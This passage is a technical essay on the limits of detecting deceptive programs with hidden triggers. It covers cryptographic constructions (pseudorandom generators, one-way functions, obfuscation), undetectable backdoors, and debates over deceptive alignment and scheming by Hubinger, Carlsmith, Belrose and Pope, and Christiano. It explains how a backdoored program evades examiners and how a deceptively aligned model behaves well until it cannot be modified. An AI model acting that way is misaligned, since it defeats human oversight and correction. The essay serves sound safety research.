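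We draw a deceptive program by picking a random seed s and setting y = G(s), which makes s a trigger. We draw an honest one by picking y uniformly from all 2n-bit strings. Occasionally the supposedly honest program also has a trigger, because a random y can be an output of G. The probability of this is at most 2^−n, since G has at most 2^n outputs, one per seed, and there are 2^(2n) strings. With 3-bit seeds, at most 8 of the 64 six-bit strings are outputs, and with 20-bit seeds the probability is below one in a million. A generator that added only one bit to its seed would not be good enough, since up to half of the longer strings could be outputs.

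Now suppose that someone has a detector for these programs. Given a 2n-bit string y that came either from G or from coin flips, they can write down P_y, run the detector on it and adopt its verdict. If the detector is efficient, so is this test, and

advantage against G ≥ advantage of the detector − 2^−n,

where the last term allows for the random strings that happen to be outputs of G. By the definition of a pseudorandom generator, every efficient test has a negligible advantage against G, which means an advantage that eventually falls below 1/p(n) for every polynomial p. The same is then true of every efficient detector.

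The argument applies whether the detector reads the code, runs it on chosen inputs, alters it and watches what changes, or does all of these. An efficient examiner with a noticeable probability of finding a trigger by testing inputs would itself be a detector, so the deceptive programs behave like honest ones on the inputs any efficient examiner tries. The argument also covers detectors that train a classifier on labelled examples, because anyone can efficiently generate as many of those examples as they like.

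Seeing many programs at once doesn't help much either, which cryptographers show with a hybrid argument. Suppose an examiner receives m programs, knows that they are either all honest or all deceptive, and flags the two kinds of batch at rates that differ by ε. Replacing the honest programs with deceptive ones, one at a time, must change the flagging rate by at least ε/m at one of the m replacements. A detector for single programs could put the program it is testing in that position and fill in the rest of the batch itself. A batch of 1,000 programs can therefore raise the best possible advantage by a factor of at most about 1,000, so a negligible advantage remains negligible.

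If the one-way function is a permutation f, every program in the honest family can be honest. Let y consist of f(x), a random string r, and a bit b in place of the parity bit in the textbook generator's output. The program has exactly one trigger, the seed (x, r), if b is the correct parity, and no trigger if b is the opposite bit, because f(x) and r determine the seed and the seed determines the parity. The two programs differ in a single bit of their text. Telling which one is honest requires predicting the parity from f(x) and r, which Goldreich and Levin proved infeasible.

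### The figures for 128-bit seeds

These statements are asymptotic, so they guarantee nothing at any particular size. A guarantee for n = 128 requires assuming that a specific generator is secure with 128-bit seeds. Suppose that no algorithm running for 2^80 steps has an advantage above one in a million against it. Then no detector running for slightly less than 2^80 steps has an advantage above one in a million plus 2^−128. The detector's step limit is slightly lower because the test against G must also copy the 256 bits of y into the program.

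The correction is 2^−128, about 3 in 10^39, which is also the maximum chance that a program from the honest family has a trigger, so the reduction loses almost nothing. The proof by Liu and Pass, by contrast, guaranteed an error rate for computing K^t so small that an examiner could have ignored it.

Trying all 2^128 seeds is infeasible. Faster attacks may exist, and nobody has ruled them out for any generator. Recent algorithms for satisfiability refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the problem takes exponential time. However, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, describe these algorithms as only slightly subexponential and consider a weaker hypothesis still plausible.

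### Triggers are short descriptions

If y is an output of G, its K^t is at most n plus a constant, because the seed and the code of G describe it. A random y almost always has a K^t close to 2n, which is about n bits more. For large n, an algorithm that estimated K^t to within n/3 bits on both kinds of string would therefore be an excellent detector if it flagged P_y whenever its estimate for y was below 1.5n.

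At n = 128, the constant makes this comparison unreliable because a generator's code can easily be longer than 128 bits. But the program already contains that code, so the examiner can use the conditional complexity of y given the code of G. This is little more than 128 bits for an output of G and nearly always close to 256 bits for a random y.

The trigger is therefore most of a short description of y. P_y is deceptive exactly when y has a seed, but the examiner has only P_y, not a short program that generates y. Detecting deception thus involves the same search for an unseen program that makes K^t hard to compute.

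### Indistinguishable programs imply one-way functions

So far one-way functions are sufficient for families of this kind. They are also necessary. Goldreich (1990), in *A Note on Computational Indistinguishability*, proved that pseudorandom generators exist if and only if there are two samplable distributions that differ statistically but that no efficient algorithm can tell apart. Two distributions X and Y differ statistically if, for some constant c and all large n, the sum

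Σ |Pr[X = a] − Pr[Y = a]|

over all strings a exceeds 1/n^c. The sum can be at most 2, and it reaches 2 when no string can come from both distributions. Honest and deceptive programs are an example of this, since no program is both. An examiner with unlimited time could separate them perfectly, so only a limit on computing time can make them look alike.

Goldreich's proof is easiest to follow in this special case. Suppose no efficient detector can tell honest programs from deceptive ones. We flip a coin to decide which kind to draw, then write a label, 0 for honest or 1 for deceptive, in front of the program. Let F be the distribution of these labelled programs, and let D be the same distribution with the label replaced by a fresh coin flip.

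The program determines its label in F, so the label adds no entropy, whereas in D the label is independent of the program and adds one bit. No efficient algorithm can tell F from D, because noticing that half of the labels in D are wrong requires telling honest programs from deceptive ones. F therefore appears to have one bit more entropy than it has. Impagliazzo, Levin and Luby named this "false entropy" in 1989 and showed how to turn it into a pseudorandom generator.

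The construction collects the extra bits from many samples. If the sampler for F uses t random bits and its output has e bits of entropy, then on average t − e bits of the randomness are missing from the output. The construction runs the sampler m times and adds a random hash, about m(t − e) bits long, of all the random bits used. The hash recovers the missing randomness, so the result has about mt bits of entropy, the same as the input. But to an efficient observer, the m labelled programs look like samples from D, so the result appears to have about m(t + 1) bits, a gain of about m. Allowing for random fluctuations uses up some of this gain, but the loss grows only in proportion to t·m^(2/3), so the gain is larger once m is well above t³. One more hash turns the result into a string that looks uniformly random and is longer than the random input, so the whole procedure is a pseudorandom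 generator.

The length of the hash depends on e, which may be hard to compute. But only a few approximate values are possible, and Håstad and colleagues showed how to build a generator without knowing which is right. When two distributions overlap, Goldreich first replaces each sample with a batch of independent ones. Large enough batches hardly overlap, and a hybrid argument shows that they remain indistinguishable.

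Together with the reduction from G, and allowing the honest family a negligible fraction of exceptions, this gives an exact answer:

*One-way functions exist if and only if some samplable distribution of honest programs and some samplable distribution of deceptive programs are indistinguishable to every efficient detector.*

Liu and Pass proved that one-way functions exist exactly when time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity, K^t, is mildly hard to compute on average over random strings. Their result bears on detection, but only through pseudorandom generators.

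The equivalence implies only that some pair of families is hard to tell apart if one-way functions exist. Many other pairs are still easy. For example, if every deceptive program in a family compared its input directly with a stored trigger, an examiner could read the trigger off the code. The equivalence also doesn't show that any ordinary way of producing programs would produce a hard pair.

If one-way functions don't exist, Goldreich's theorem guarantees an efficient detector for every samplable pair of distributions. But the detector may be different for each pair, its advantage may be as small as 1/polynomial, and it may work at infinitely many program sizes while failing at infinitely many others. This last limit comes from the definition of indistinguishability, which requires every efficient detector to fail at all large sizes, so a detector that succeeds at infinitely many sizes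 is enough to make a pair distinguishable.

The requirement that the distributions be efficiently samplable matters too. Goldreich and Hugo Krawczyk had already shown in 1989, by a counting argument and without unproved assumptions, that there are statistically different distributions that no efficient algorithm can tell apart, but those distributions are not efficiently samplable. Their result doesn't give an unconditional result about triggers in circuits, because if P = NP, an efficient algorithm can decide whether any circuit has a trigger, provided that judging a single output is efficient.

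The equivalence also concerns samplers that run on ordinary computers. *On the computational hardness needed for quantum cryptography* (2022) studies the corresponding pairs of quantum states. Proving that indistinguishable pairs of ordinary distributions exist would also prove that P ≠ NP, and the paper examines whether there is any similar barrier to proving that indistinguishable quantum pairs exist.

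### What the examiner can still see

P_y contains a line that compares G(x) with a stored string, followed by instructions for pursuing another goal. The honest programs contain the same line and instructions, but no input activates those instructions. An examiner can read all of the code but can't see whether any input meets the condition.

*Hopes, fears, and software obfuscation* (Barak, 2016), a survey for general readers, gives a good example of such a program. A few lines of Python go through the even numbers from 4 upwards, stop at the first one that is not the sum of two primes, and only then print "Hello world!". According to Goldbach's conjecture, there is no such number. When Barak wrote, nobody had proved or refuted the conjecture, so anyone could see the print instruction but nobody knew whether the program would ever reach it.

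An examiner who can't decide whether a branch is reachable can still reject every program with an unexplained branch of this kind. This policy is safe because it catches every deceptive program in the family, but it also rejects every honest one, so the detector's advantage is zero. The examiner can instead replace the instructions in the branch with the intended action. This doesn't change how an honest P_y behaves, and it disables the trigger in a deceptive one, so the examiner can apply the fix without knowing which kind of program it is.

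These policies are harder to apply to programs that need such conditions. A login program may compare a hash of the typed password with a stored value, and deleting the branch that runs on a match would lock everyone out. An examiner may be unable to tell from the code alone whether any password produces the stored value. But ordinary software often makes this comparison, so it is weak evidence of a concealed goal.

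It is also easy to judge a single input x to P_y by computing G(x) and comparing it with y. In *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies AI alignment, asks more generally whether an efficient algorithm can always tell which of two clearly distinct mechanisms produced a given output.

### Can the condition itself be hidden?

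Hiding the other goal as well as the trigger would require program text that conceals what the program contains, which is what obfuscation aims to produce. An obfuscator takes a program and returns another that behaves the same, is at most polynomially longer and slower, and is unintelligible in some precise sense.

The strongest natural sense is the "virtual black box". It requires that anyone who reads the obfuscated program learn nothing they couldn't have learned by running it on inputs of their choice. Formally, for every efficient algorithm A that reads the obfuscated circuit O(C), there must be an efficient algorithm S that can only query C, such that

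|Pr[A(O(C)) = 1] − Pr[S^C = 1]|

is negligible in the size of C for every circuit C. (S also receives the size of C.) If such an obfuscator existed, static detection would be no easier than testing from outside, which is hopeless for rare triggers.

No obfuscator can do this for all programs. *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010, the full version of a 2001 paper) proves this using the fact that someone who has a program's code can feed that code to another program. Let α and β be two random k-bit strings. Let C be a program that returns β on input α and zeros on every other input, and let Z be a program that always returns zeros. Let D be a program that takes another program as input, runs it on α, and returns 1 if the result is β and 0 otherwise.

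Someone who can only submit inputs to C and D has almost no chance of finding one that gives a nonzero output, so they can't tell C from Z. Someone who has the code can run D on the other program, which gives 1 if that program is C and almost certainly 0 if it is Z. This works however thoroughly the code is scrambled, because scrambling doesn't change what the programs do. Joining C and D, with an added input bit that selects between them, gives a single program that nobody can obfuscate.

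For circuits, the obfuscated C may be too long to fit into the fixed-size input of D, so Barak and colleagues build a more elaborate D from one-way functions. An efficient obfuscator would itself yield the one-way functions this D needs, so efficient obfuscators can be ruled out without any unproven assumption. If one-way functions exist, even an obfuscator with unlimited computing time fails to hide one particular bit of information.

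C differs from Z only on a single rare input, so the two resemble a deceptive program and an honest one. A reader who is also given D can always detect that such an input exists, however the programs are rewritten. In some cases, therefore, reading code is always more informative than testing it.

Barak and colleagues considered a conjecture that would have ruled this out, a version of Rice's theorem for circuits. The conjecture is that if an efficient algorithm can decide a property of a circuit's behaviour by reading the circuit, another efficient algorithm can decide it by only querying the circuit. For example, one query is enough to decide whether a circuit outputs 0 on the all-zero input. If one-way functions exist, the conjecture is false for problems in which the circuit is guaranteed to come from a restricted set. Barak and colleagues left open the version without this guarantee.

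The impossibility result rules out only an obfuscator that works for every program, and its proof uses an example that Barak and colleagues themselves call somewhat contrived. It may still be possible to obfuscate particular families of programs, including deceptive ones.

### Indistinguishability obfuscation

Barak and colleagues also proposed a weaker requirement, indistinguishability obfuscation, that their proof doesn't rule out. It requires that no efficient algorithm can tell apart the obfuscated forms of two circuits with the same size and behaviour. It doesn't apply to circuits that behave differently.

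Barak's survey illustrates the idea with a credit card number. If the number appears only in a comment, the obfuscated program must not reveal it, because an equally long program with a different comment behaves the same way, but no obfuscator can hide the number if the program outputs it on input 0. The case is less clear for information that affects behaviour but is hard to extract from it, such as a decryption key the program uses internally. The definition protects the key if some equivalent program doesn't leak it, but then one might as well have used that program from the start.

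The weaker requirement, indistinguishability obfuscation, is still strong. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, a routine that searches for two primes adding up to a given even number always succeeds, so its obfuscated form must look like that of an equally long routine that just returns "true". An indistinguishability obfuscator O is also the best available in one respect, because with enough padding it hides whatever any other method hides. Suppose another method O′ hides a difference between two programs. Applying O to the output of O′ keeps that difference hidden. The result looks the same as O applied to the original program, padded to the same length, because the two inputs to O behave identically, so O hides the difference without O′.

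For the programs P_y, it hides the condition and the other goal along with the trigger. Let H be a plain honest program that has no second branch, padded to the length of P_y, and compare three distributions:

1. O(H);
2. O(P_y) with a random y;
3. O(P_y) with y = G(s).

A random y is almost never an output of G, so P_y almost always behaves exactly like H, and no efficient algorithm can tell O(P_y) from O(H). The instructions for the other goal then never affect what the program does, like the comment with the card number. Replacing the random y with an output of G makes no detectable difference either, because anyone who could detect the change could break G by building P_y from a given y, obfuscating it and testing the result. So no efficient detector can tell an obfuscated deceptive program from an obfuscated H, which contains no trace of another goal. The detector's advantage is at most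 the sum of three negligible quantities: the best advantage against O, the best advantage against G, and the 2^−n probability that a random y is an output of G.

The last replacement works only if the obfuscator is efficient. An inefficient obfuscator could return the alphabetically first circuit with the same size and behavior as its input. This satisfies the definition perfectly, but it would make the deceptive programs easy to identify, because H and every honest P_y would become the same text and every deceptive P_y would become a different one. If P = NP, this obfuscator is efficient, but then pseudorandom generators don't exist. Indistinguishability obfuscation therefore hides the deceptive programs here only if one-way functions also exist.

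The existence of one-way functions does not settle whether efficient indistinguishability obfuscators exist, and the known constructions need stronger assumptions. Sanjam Garg and colleagues proposed the first candidate in 2013. *Separating Quantum Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Falsifiable Assumptions* (2026) reports that there is now a construction from well-founded assumptions, but that quantum computers could break one of them, which concerns bilinear maps. It adds that nobody has a replacement that is both well founded and safe against quantum attacks. Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025) report that all current candidates based on lattices, the usual source of quantum-resistant cryptography, rely on new and non-standard assumptions, many of which researchers have broken.

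The early constructions were also far from practical. The only implementation Barak knew of when he wrote his survey turned a circuit of 16 OR gates into a 31-gigabyte program. This doesn't affect the existence result, which requires only polynomial size, but a program that long would hardly count as short.

Even an ideal obfuscator of this kind doesn't hide that a program has been obfuscated. An examiner could therefore reject every unreadable program, just as one could reject every P_y for its suspicious branch. In machine learning, however, that rule would exclude most large neural networks, because researchers understand their workings only in part. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under cryptographic assumptions, some learned models can contain undetectable backdoors.

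## How simple can a program be and still be hard to check?

The hard-to-check programs P_y share a template and differ only in the stored string y. In a deceptive program, the generator G produces y from a seed. The template stays the same as the seeds get longer, so the minimum program length depends on how short the seeds can be.

### Short secrets don't stay secret

An examiner who knows that a trigger depends on a k-bit key can try all 2^k keys. A 20-bit key takes about a million trials, and a 40-bit key takes about 18 minutes at a billion trials a second. At that rate, a 128-bit key would take about 10^22 years. For a program with n-bit inputs, an efficient detector can take n^c steps for some constant c, so it can find any key of up to about c log₂ n bits.

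A counting argument applies to short programs however they conceal their goals, with or without a key. There are fewer than 2^(ℓ+1) programs of at most ℓ bits. For ℓ = 20 that is about two million, and a table with a one-bit verdict on each takes 256 kilobytes. For ℓ = c log₂ n there are fewer than 2n^c programs, so the table's size is polynomial in n. The same count applies to long programs with short descriptions, since each description yields only one program.

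The examiner can easily fill in the table when honest and deceptive programs come from two samplable distributions, because the examiner can run the samplers and get programs that are already labelled correctly. If there are M possible programs and the examiner makes 100 × M draws, the next draw will be missing from the table less than 0.4 per cent of the time.

A provably hard family must therefore contain an incompressible part longer than any constant multiple of log n, though it need not be much longer. If the best attack on k-bit seeds takes about 2^(k/2) steps, seeds of (log₂ n)² bits are enough, which is about 100 bits for n = 1,000. If we assume only that one-way functions exist, n^ε bits are enough for any constant ε > 0, because an algorithm that runs in time polynomial in n also runs in time polynomial in the seed length.

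### One program on its own

Asymptotic hardness implies nothing about one fixed program. Suppose one detector outputs "honest" for every input and another outputs "deceptive" for every input. One of them is correct about the program, and no detector can be faster. If the program has a trigger, there is also a short program that prints it. But we may not know which detector is correct or what the short program contains.

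Cryptographers have the same problem with hash functions, which map strings of any length to n bits. A good hash function should be collision-resistant, meaning that nobody can find two strings with the same output. But Rogaway (2007) points out in *Formalizing Human Ignorance* that at least two strings of at most n bits must collide, because there are more such strings than outputs. A program that contains such a pair and prints it is short and fast. Researchers published a collision for SHA-1, a US standard hash function, in 2017. The program that prints it would have been just as short twenty years earlier.

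Cryptographers traditionally avoid this problem by treating the function as a random member of a large family. Rogaway finds this unconvincing for SHA-1, since the US standards agency never said it had picked the function at random. He proposes instead to state each theorem as an explicit reduction, showing that if you know an effective way to attack a protocol, you also know an effective way to find collisions in its hash function.

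The argument about P_y already has this form, because anyone with a working detector for programs with 128-bit seeds also has a working attack on G at that size. As long as nobody knows such an attack, nobody knows how to sort these programs reliably. Someone may still know the answer for a particular program, for example because they drew it and remember whether y came from a seed.

### What a random key costs

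Under the simplicity prior, adding a random 128-bit key multiplies a program's weight by 2^−128, or about 3 in 10^39. A rule that picks the shortest program that does well on the examiner's tests would never pick one with such a key if the program did equally well without it.

If the rule instead draws programs at random in proportion to their weight, the programs for all 2^128 possible keys together have as much weight as the template would have by itself. So only the code that uses the key makes the family as a whole less likely to be drawn.

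In the version of the hard family that uses a one-way permutation f, one stored bit decides whether a program is deceptive. If f(x) and the random string r are 128 bits each, there are 2^257 such programs, all the same length, and exactly half are deceptive. A randomly drawn program that begins with this template is therefore deceptive with probability one half. If f is secure at this size, no feasible detector can do much better than guessing.

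The code for f also adds to the program's length. A program that compares its input directly with a stored trigger behaves the same way without f. If f takes 500 bits, the simplicity prior gives the direct version about 2^500 times the weight. The prior therefore puts most of the weight of this deceptive behaviour on a form that is easy to check, unless the program needs f for something else. For example, a program that handles passwords may already contain a suitable function, and referring to it takes only a few extra bits.

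### Triggers that need no random key

The trigger can also be the solution to a published problem. Paul Christiano suggested the example of a program that misbehaves only when its input contains the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a public factoring contest. Nobody has published the factors, so an examiner can't produce the trigger, but if someone publishes them one day, the program may well come across them in ordinary use. Evan Hubinger discusses this example in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019) and points out that any condition would work if it is easier to check than to satisfy.

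Storing RSA-2048 outright takes 2,048 bits, but a program that already contains a large body of facts, including this number, only needs to point to it. Picking one item out of a million takes 20 bits, which divides the program's weight by about a million. This is a much smaller reduction than a 128-bit key would cause.

However, the counting argument applies to anything that can be specified in only 20 bits. An examiner could list a million published problems and work out, for each one, whether a program that uses it as a condition has a trigger. For RSA-2048 the answer is yes, because the number is known not to be prime and so has factors. Anyone who reads the code and understands the comparison can tell that the program is deceptive, even though testing would not reveal it.

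Hubinger also considers conditions that may have no solution. For example, a program might misbehave on an input whose hash under SHA-512, another standard function, is all zeros. Such an input very probably exists, but nobody has proved it, so the examiner has to leave that entry in the table blank. A sampler can't supply the label, as it could for P_y, because nobody built this problem from a known answer. So there are deceptive-looking programs with very short descriptions that nobody can currently judge. No theorem guarantees that this will remain true, and one published solution would settle the question for every program that uses the same problem.

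### Hard cases under a simplicity prior

One might hope that a random draw from a simplicity prior would usually be easy to check. Li and Vitanyi (1992), in *Average case complexity under the universal distribution equals worst-case complexity*, proved a theorem that points the other way. The universal distribution gives each string x the weight

m(x) = 2^−K(x),

where K(x) is the description length without a time limit, in a version where every program marks its own end. The theorem states that, for any algorithm that always halts, the average running time under m is the worst-case running time up to a constant factor.

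Their example is quicksort, a sorting method whose simple version takes about n log n steps on a randomly ordered list of n items, but about n² on a list that is already sorted. Sorted lists are rare, so they hardly affect the ordinary average. But they have short descriptions, so m gives them a lot of weight, and the average under m is of order n².

The proof uses the fact that m dominates every distribution P that an algorithm can approximate from below. For each such P there is a constant c with

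m(x) ≥ P(x)/c for every x,

where c is about 2 to the power of the length of the shortest program for P. Now take an algorithm A. For each length n, let P put all the weight that m gives to n-bit inputs on a single one, the first input on which A takes longest. An algorithm can find this input by running A on everything, so the domination applies. Under m, the slowest input therefore has at least a 1/c share of the weight at its length, and the average time is at least the worst-case time divided by c.

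Li and Vitanyi conclude that, unless P = NP, every algorithm that solves an NP-complete problem takes more than polynomial time on average under the universal distribution m. Deciding whether a circuit has a trigger is NP-complete if a single output can be judged efficiently. So if P ≠ NP, any detector that is always right about circuits also takes more than polynomial time on average under m. This follows without any cryptographic assumption.

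The same construction works for a fast detector that makes mistakes. If P puts the weight at each size on the first circuit that the detector misjudges, then under m the detector errs with probability at least 1/c at every size where it errs at all.

But c may be enormous. The program for P has to contain the detector's own code, so a one-megabyte detector could have a c of around 2^8,000,000. The theorem would then guarantee an error rate of only one in 2^8,000,000, too low for any examiner to notice. The guarantee also gets weaker as the detector gets longer, which makes sense because a longer detector can store the right answers to more of the simple cases.

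### A version with a time limit

No algorithm can compute m, and finding the slowest input can take exponential time, so it is unclear what the theorem implies for a real process that produces programs. Li and Vitanyi ask whether a version exists for distributions that an efficient algorithm can compute.

Here is one way to add a time limit. Feed coin flips to a general-purpose machine as its program, stop it after t steps, and let M_t(x) be the probability that it has output x. Suppose that D is a samplable distribution, and that its sampler has a code of d bits and finishes in time. With probability 2^−d, the first d coin flips spell out the sampler's code, and the machine can use the remaining flips as the sampler's random choices. So

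M_t(x) ≥ 2^−d · D(x) for every x.

If a detector errs on a fraction δ of the programs from D, it errs with probability at least 2^−d · δ under M_t. This step needs no unproved assumption. In *Time-Bounded Universal Distributions*, Antunes and Fortnow (2005) use a hardness assumption they consider reasonable to show that 2^−K^t(x), which depends only on the length of the shortest fast program for x, is also universal among samplable distributions.

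Let D be an equal mix of honest and deceptive programs that no efficient detector can tell apart, and let d be the length of its sampler. Every efficient detector then errs on nearly half of the draws from D, and so errs under M_t with probability at least about 2^−(d+1). This bound is better than the one without a time limit because d doesn't depend on the detector, so a single hard family sets a minimum error rate for all efficient detectors, however long their code is.

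If the sampler takes 1,000 bits, that minimum is about one in 10^301, so someone who drew programs directly from M_t would in practice never see a member of the family.

However, people want a program that does some difficult job, not one drawn directly from the prior. All such programs have tiny weights, so we have to compare them with each other. If the shortest honest program for the job has a million bits and a hard-to-check deceptive family needs e more bits, the family has about 2^−e times the weight of that honest program. When e is 1,000, we can still ignore the family. But a program that does a difficult job may already contain a suitable one-way function and the machinery for pursuing many different goals, so e could be much smaller. The ratio is about one in a billion if e is 30, and about one in a thousand if e is 10.

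If the intended goal takes many bits to write down and the concealed goal takes few, the deceptive program may be the shorter one, which would make e negative.

### Are deceptive programs simpler?

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger (2022) argues that they may well be. He compares three kinds of AI model that behave perfectly in training and fully understand what their trainers want. An internally aligned model has the intended goal written into it. A corrigibly aligned model aims to find out what its trainers want and do it. A deceptively aligned model, like the robot on the grid, has some other long-term goal and behaves well only until its trainers can no longer modify it.

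Hubinger's counting argument is that there is essentially one way to be internally aligned but a huge number of ways to be deceptively aligned, because a deceptively aligned model can have almost any long-term goal. His simplicity argument splits a model into a description of the world, a procedure for making plans, and a goal. All three kinds of model he compares need roughly the same description and procedure, so only the goal differs in length. The internally aligned model has to contain the full intended goal, while the deceptive one can have the simplest possible long-term goal. As the intended goal gets more complicated, the deceptive model should eventually be shorter. It has to do some extra reasoning each time it runs, but Hubinger treats this as making the model slower, not longer.

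*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) takes the counting argument seriously but doubts its strict form, which treats every model that does well in training as equally likely. By analogy, knowing that Bob's area has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one tells us little about where he ate if he may prefer Mexican food. Training might also easily overcome a very lopsided count. If there are 2^100 deceptive goals for every other goal, and each training step can at least halve the range of goals that remain, then 100 extra steps are enough to cancel the imbalance. A large training run may have more than a million steps. Carlsmith gives more weight to a "hazy" version, in which the many ways to end up with a deceptive model are a reason to take the possibility seriously but don't let us calculate its probability.

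Carlsmith thinks a deceptive model probably saves very few parameters by having a simpler goal. It still needs a concept of the intended goal to act as if it shared that goal, so it saves bits only if pointing to the simpler goal takes less code than pointing to the intended one. Even if the model has 2^50 concepts, 50 bits are enough to point to any of them. At one parameter per bit, the saving is at most about 50 parameters out of perhaps a trillion. The extra reasoning that deception requires might also take parameters, which would reduce or eliminate the saving.

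Fifty parameters are a tiny part of the model's capacity, but under the simplicity prior, saving 50 bits makes a program about 10^15 times more probable. So the saving is negligible or overwhelming depending on whether training weights models in anything like this way, which nobody has established. The comparison also depends on the choice of machine, because an interpreter that lets one machine run another's programs may take thousands of bits, which could easily reverse a difference of 50.

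Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject the counting argument. They point out that the same reasoning would show that neural networks never generalise, when in fact trained networks do. In one experiment, a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million pairs of such numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so nearly all the functions that fit the 992 examples are wrong almost everywhere else. Networks can also represent functions that fit the training data but fail elsewhere. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks that were almost perfect on the training data and no better than chance on new data, and their parameters were often close to those of the good networks that ordinary training finds.

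This refutes the strict counting argument but is much weaker evidence against the simplicity argument. Addition has a short program, while storing the 992 training answers alone takes about 14,000 bits, so a simplicity prior correctly predicts that the network will learn to add.

Belrose and Pope's reply to the simplicity argument depends on what "simple" means. If it means having a short code in a language that gives short codes to likely hypotheses, then calling deceptive models simple just assumes that they are likely. If it means being the kind of function neural networks actually tend to learn, they think the evidence is against deception. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little, but a deceptive model has to change its behaviour sharply in response to a subtle cue. Belrose and Pope also doubt that training produces a separate slot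 for a goal, as Hubinger's comparison assumes, because it is usually more efficient to specialise the whole network for its task.

The point about smooth functions applies less to the rarest triggers. A program that misbehaves on one input in 2^128 has almost exactly the same outputs as one that never misbehaves, so a preference for smooth outputs would barely disfavor it. But the network would still have to learn the irregular function that recognises the trigger, and ordinary training does little to push it toward that function.

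### How common and how hard to detect

Suppose that a fraction p of the programs from some source are deceptive, and that a detector flags a fraction a of the deceptive ones and b of the honest ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a flagged program is deceptive is

p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·b).

If a and b are equal, this equals p, so a flag doesn't change the risk, whether it was one in a million or one in two.

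Cryptographic hardness limits the difference between a and b for particular families of programs, whatever the value of p. The counting and simplicity arguments are about p. Even if they are right and most trained models are deceptive, the deception might be plain to anyone who reads the code. An examiner might also be unable to recognise a rare deceptive model if Belrose and Pope are right that deception is unlikely to arise. When a and b are nearly equal, inspecting the finished program does little to reduce the risk, but selecting programs by a different rule might reduce p.

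## Would choosing the smallest circuit exclude deception?

Choosing the smallest circuit that does a task well, meaning the one with the fewest gates, might make deceptive programs rarer. The machinery for a concealed goal takes gates, so this rule might remove it.

Christiano (2018), in *Open question*, asked whether the smallest circuit for a task can contain an optimiser with its own goal, which he calls a "daemon". A daemon might make good predictions only because it has realised that good predictors survive, and may stop making them when conditions change. He was fairly convinced that picking the shortest program can produce daemons, because a short program can use a vast amount of computing time, but he suspected that picking the smallest circuit can't.

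### Skipping to "yes"

Suppose a circuit first computes whether to predict well, concludes that it should, and then does so. Christiano's intuition is that a smaller circuit can omit the first step and go straight to predicting well, which also removes the reasoning that could lead it to stop. Another version of his intuition is that any daemon that solves the problem must contain a part that does the actual work, and that part is a smaller circuit.

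We can prove this in a simple case. Suppose that a circuit's score on a task depends only on its outputs on some set S of inputs. If a gate gives the same value on every input in S, we can replace it with that value, which removes at least one gate without changing any output on S. So the smallest circuit with a given score has no gate that is constant on S.

Choosing the smallest circuit excludes the hard-to-check programs P_y. Written as a circuit, P_y has a gate that outputs 1 when G(x) = y. If no trigger is in S, that gate outputs 0 on all of S, so a smaller circuit can give the same outputs on S without the gate, the copy of G that feeds it, or the instructions for the other goal. The honest programs in the family aren't minimal either, so the rule rejects them too and picks a circuit with no second branch, without anyone having to tell the honest programs from the deceptive ones.

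The proof works only if a single gate determines whether the circuit behaves badly. In another circuit, every gate might take both values on S, and bad behaviour might result only from a combination of values that never occurs on S. That circuit would be deceptive but have no gate that one could simply delete.

For some tasks, the smallest circuit may well contain a daemon. If the task is to predict the moves of a player who is waiting for a chance to cheat, an accurate circuit may have to contain a model of that player. Christiano's question is about "generic" problems, which don't require modeling a schemer in this way, but he had no exact definition of "generic" or "daemon." He expected better definitions to emerge from attempts at a proof.

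### Why obfuscation is an obstacle

The natural way to prove that the smallest circuits contain no daemons is to give a method that turns any circuit with a daemon into a smaller one that does the task equally well. Christiano points out that cryptographic obfuscation may hide the daemon, in which case no efficient method could do this. This possibility rules out most of the obvious proof strategies.

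He states this informally, but the earlier result about obfuscated programs supports a version of it. Anyone can check whether an efficient method for shrinking circuits has succeeded by counting gates and estimating the new circuit's score on random inputs. If the method succeeded noticeably more often on obfuscated deceptive circuits than on obfuscated honest ones, it could be used as an efficient detector. But if one-way functions and efficient indistinguishability obfuscators exist, there is no efficient detector for those circuits. So the method would have to succeed about as often on the honest circuits, which means it can't rely on finding the concealed goal and removing it.

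However, proving that a smaller circuit exists doesn't necessarily give an efficient way to find it. For example, suppose a gate in a circuit computes the value of a complicated logical formula with no satisfying assignment. The gate always outputs 0, so a smaller circuit exists. But an efficient method that always recognised such constant gates would also decide satisfiability, so P would equal NP.

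The same reasoning covers many obfuscated circuits. Suppose someone obfuscates a deceptive circuit that has a separate gate for the trigger. If the obfuscation doesn't reduce the number of gates, the result is still larger than the original circuit without the trigger. So the obfuscated circuit isn't the smallest, even if nobody who sees only that circuit can find a smaller one. A complete proof would also have to cover circuits whose deception was never a separate part.

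### A smallest circuit that learns

Hubinger (2019), in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, describes how the smallest circuit could be deceptive. It may contain a learning algorithm instead of fixed behavior, and that algorithm may produce something deceptive when the circuit runs.

He describes a task by its states, the actions available in each state, the effects of those actions and the rewards. A policy chooses an action in every state, and V_T(π) is the expected total reward of policy π on task T. The argument has four steps.

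1. Take a collection of tasks such as "classify this image according to this training data". Assume that the smallest circuit whose average reward over the collection is at least B works by searching for a good policy for the task at hand and then running it. Call this circuit π_learn.
2. Assume that on one task in the collection, T_bad, the search finds a deceptive policy.
3. Combine the m tasks in the collection into one big task, T_all. Each run of T_all starts by picking one of the original tasks at random, and no action leads from one task to another. The expected reward V_T_all(π) is therefore (1/m) Σ V_T(π), the average over the collection.
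4. A circuit gets at least B on T_all exactly when it averages at least B on the collection. So π_learn is also the smallest circuit for T_all, and it behaves deceptively in some states of T_all, namely those that come from T_bad.

The argument about constant gates doesn't exclude this circuit. The search gates are active on every task, and no gates are dedicated to the deceptive policy, because the circuit computes that policy from the data it receives. And since B is a threshold for average performance, the circuit can do badly on T_bad and still qualify.

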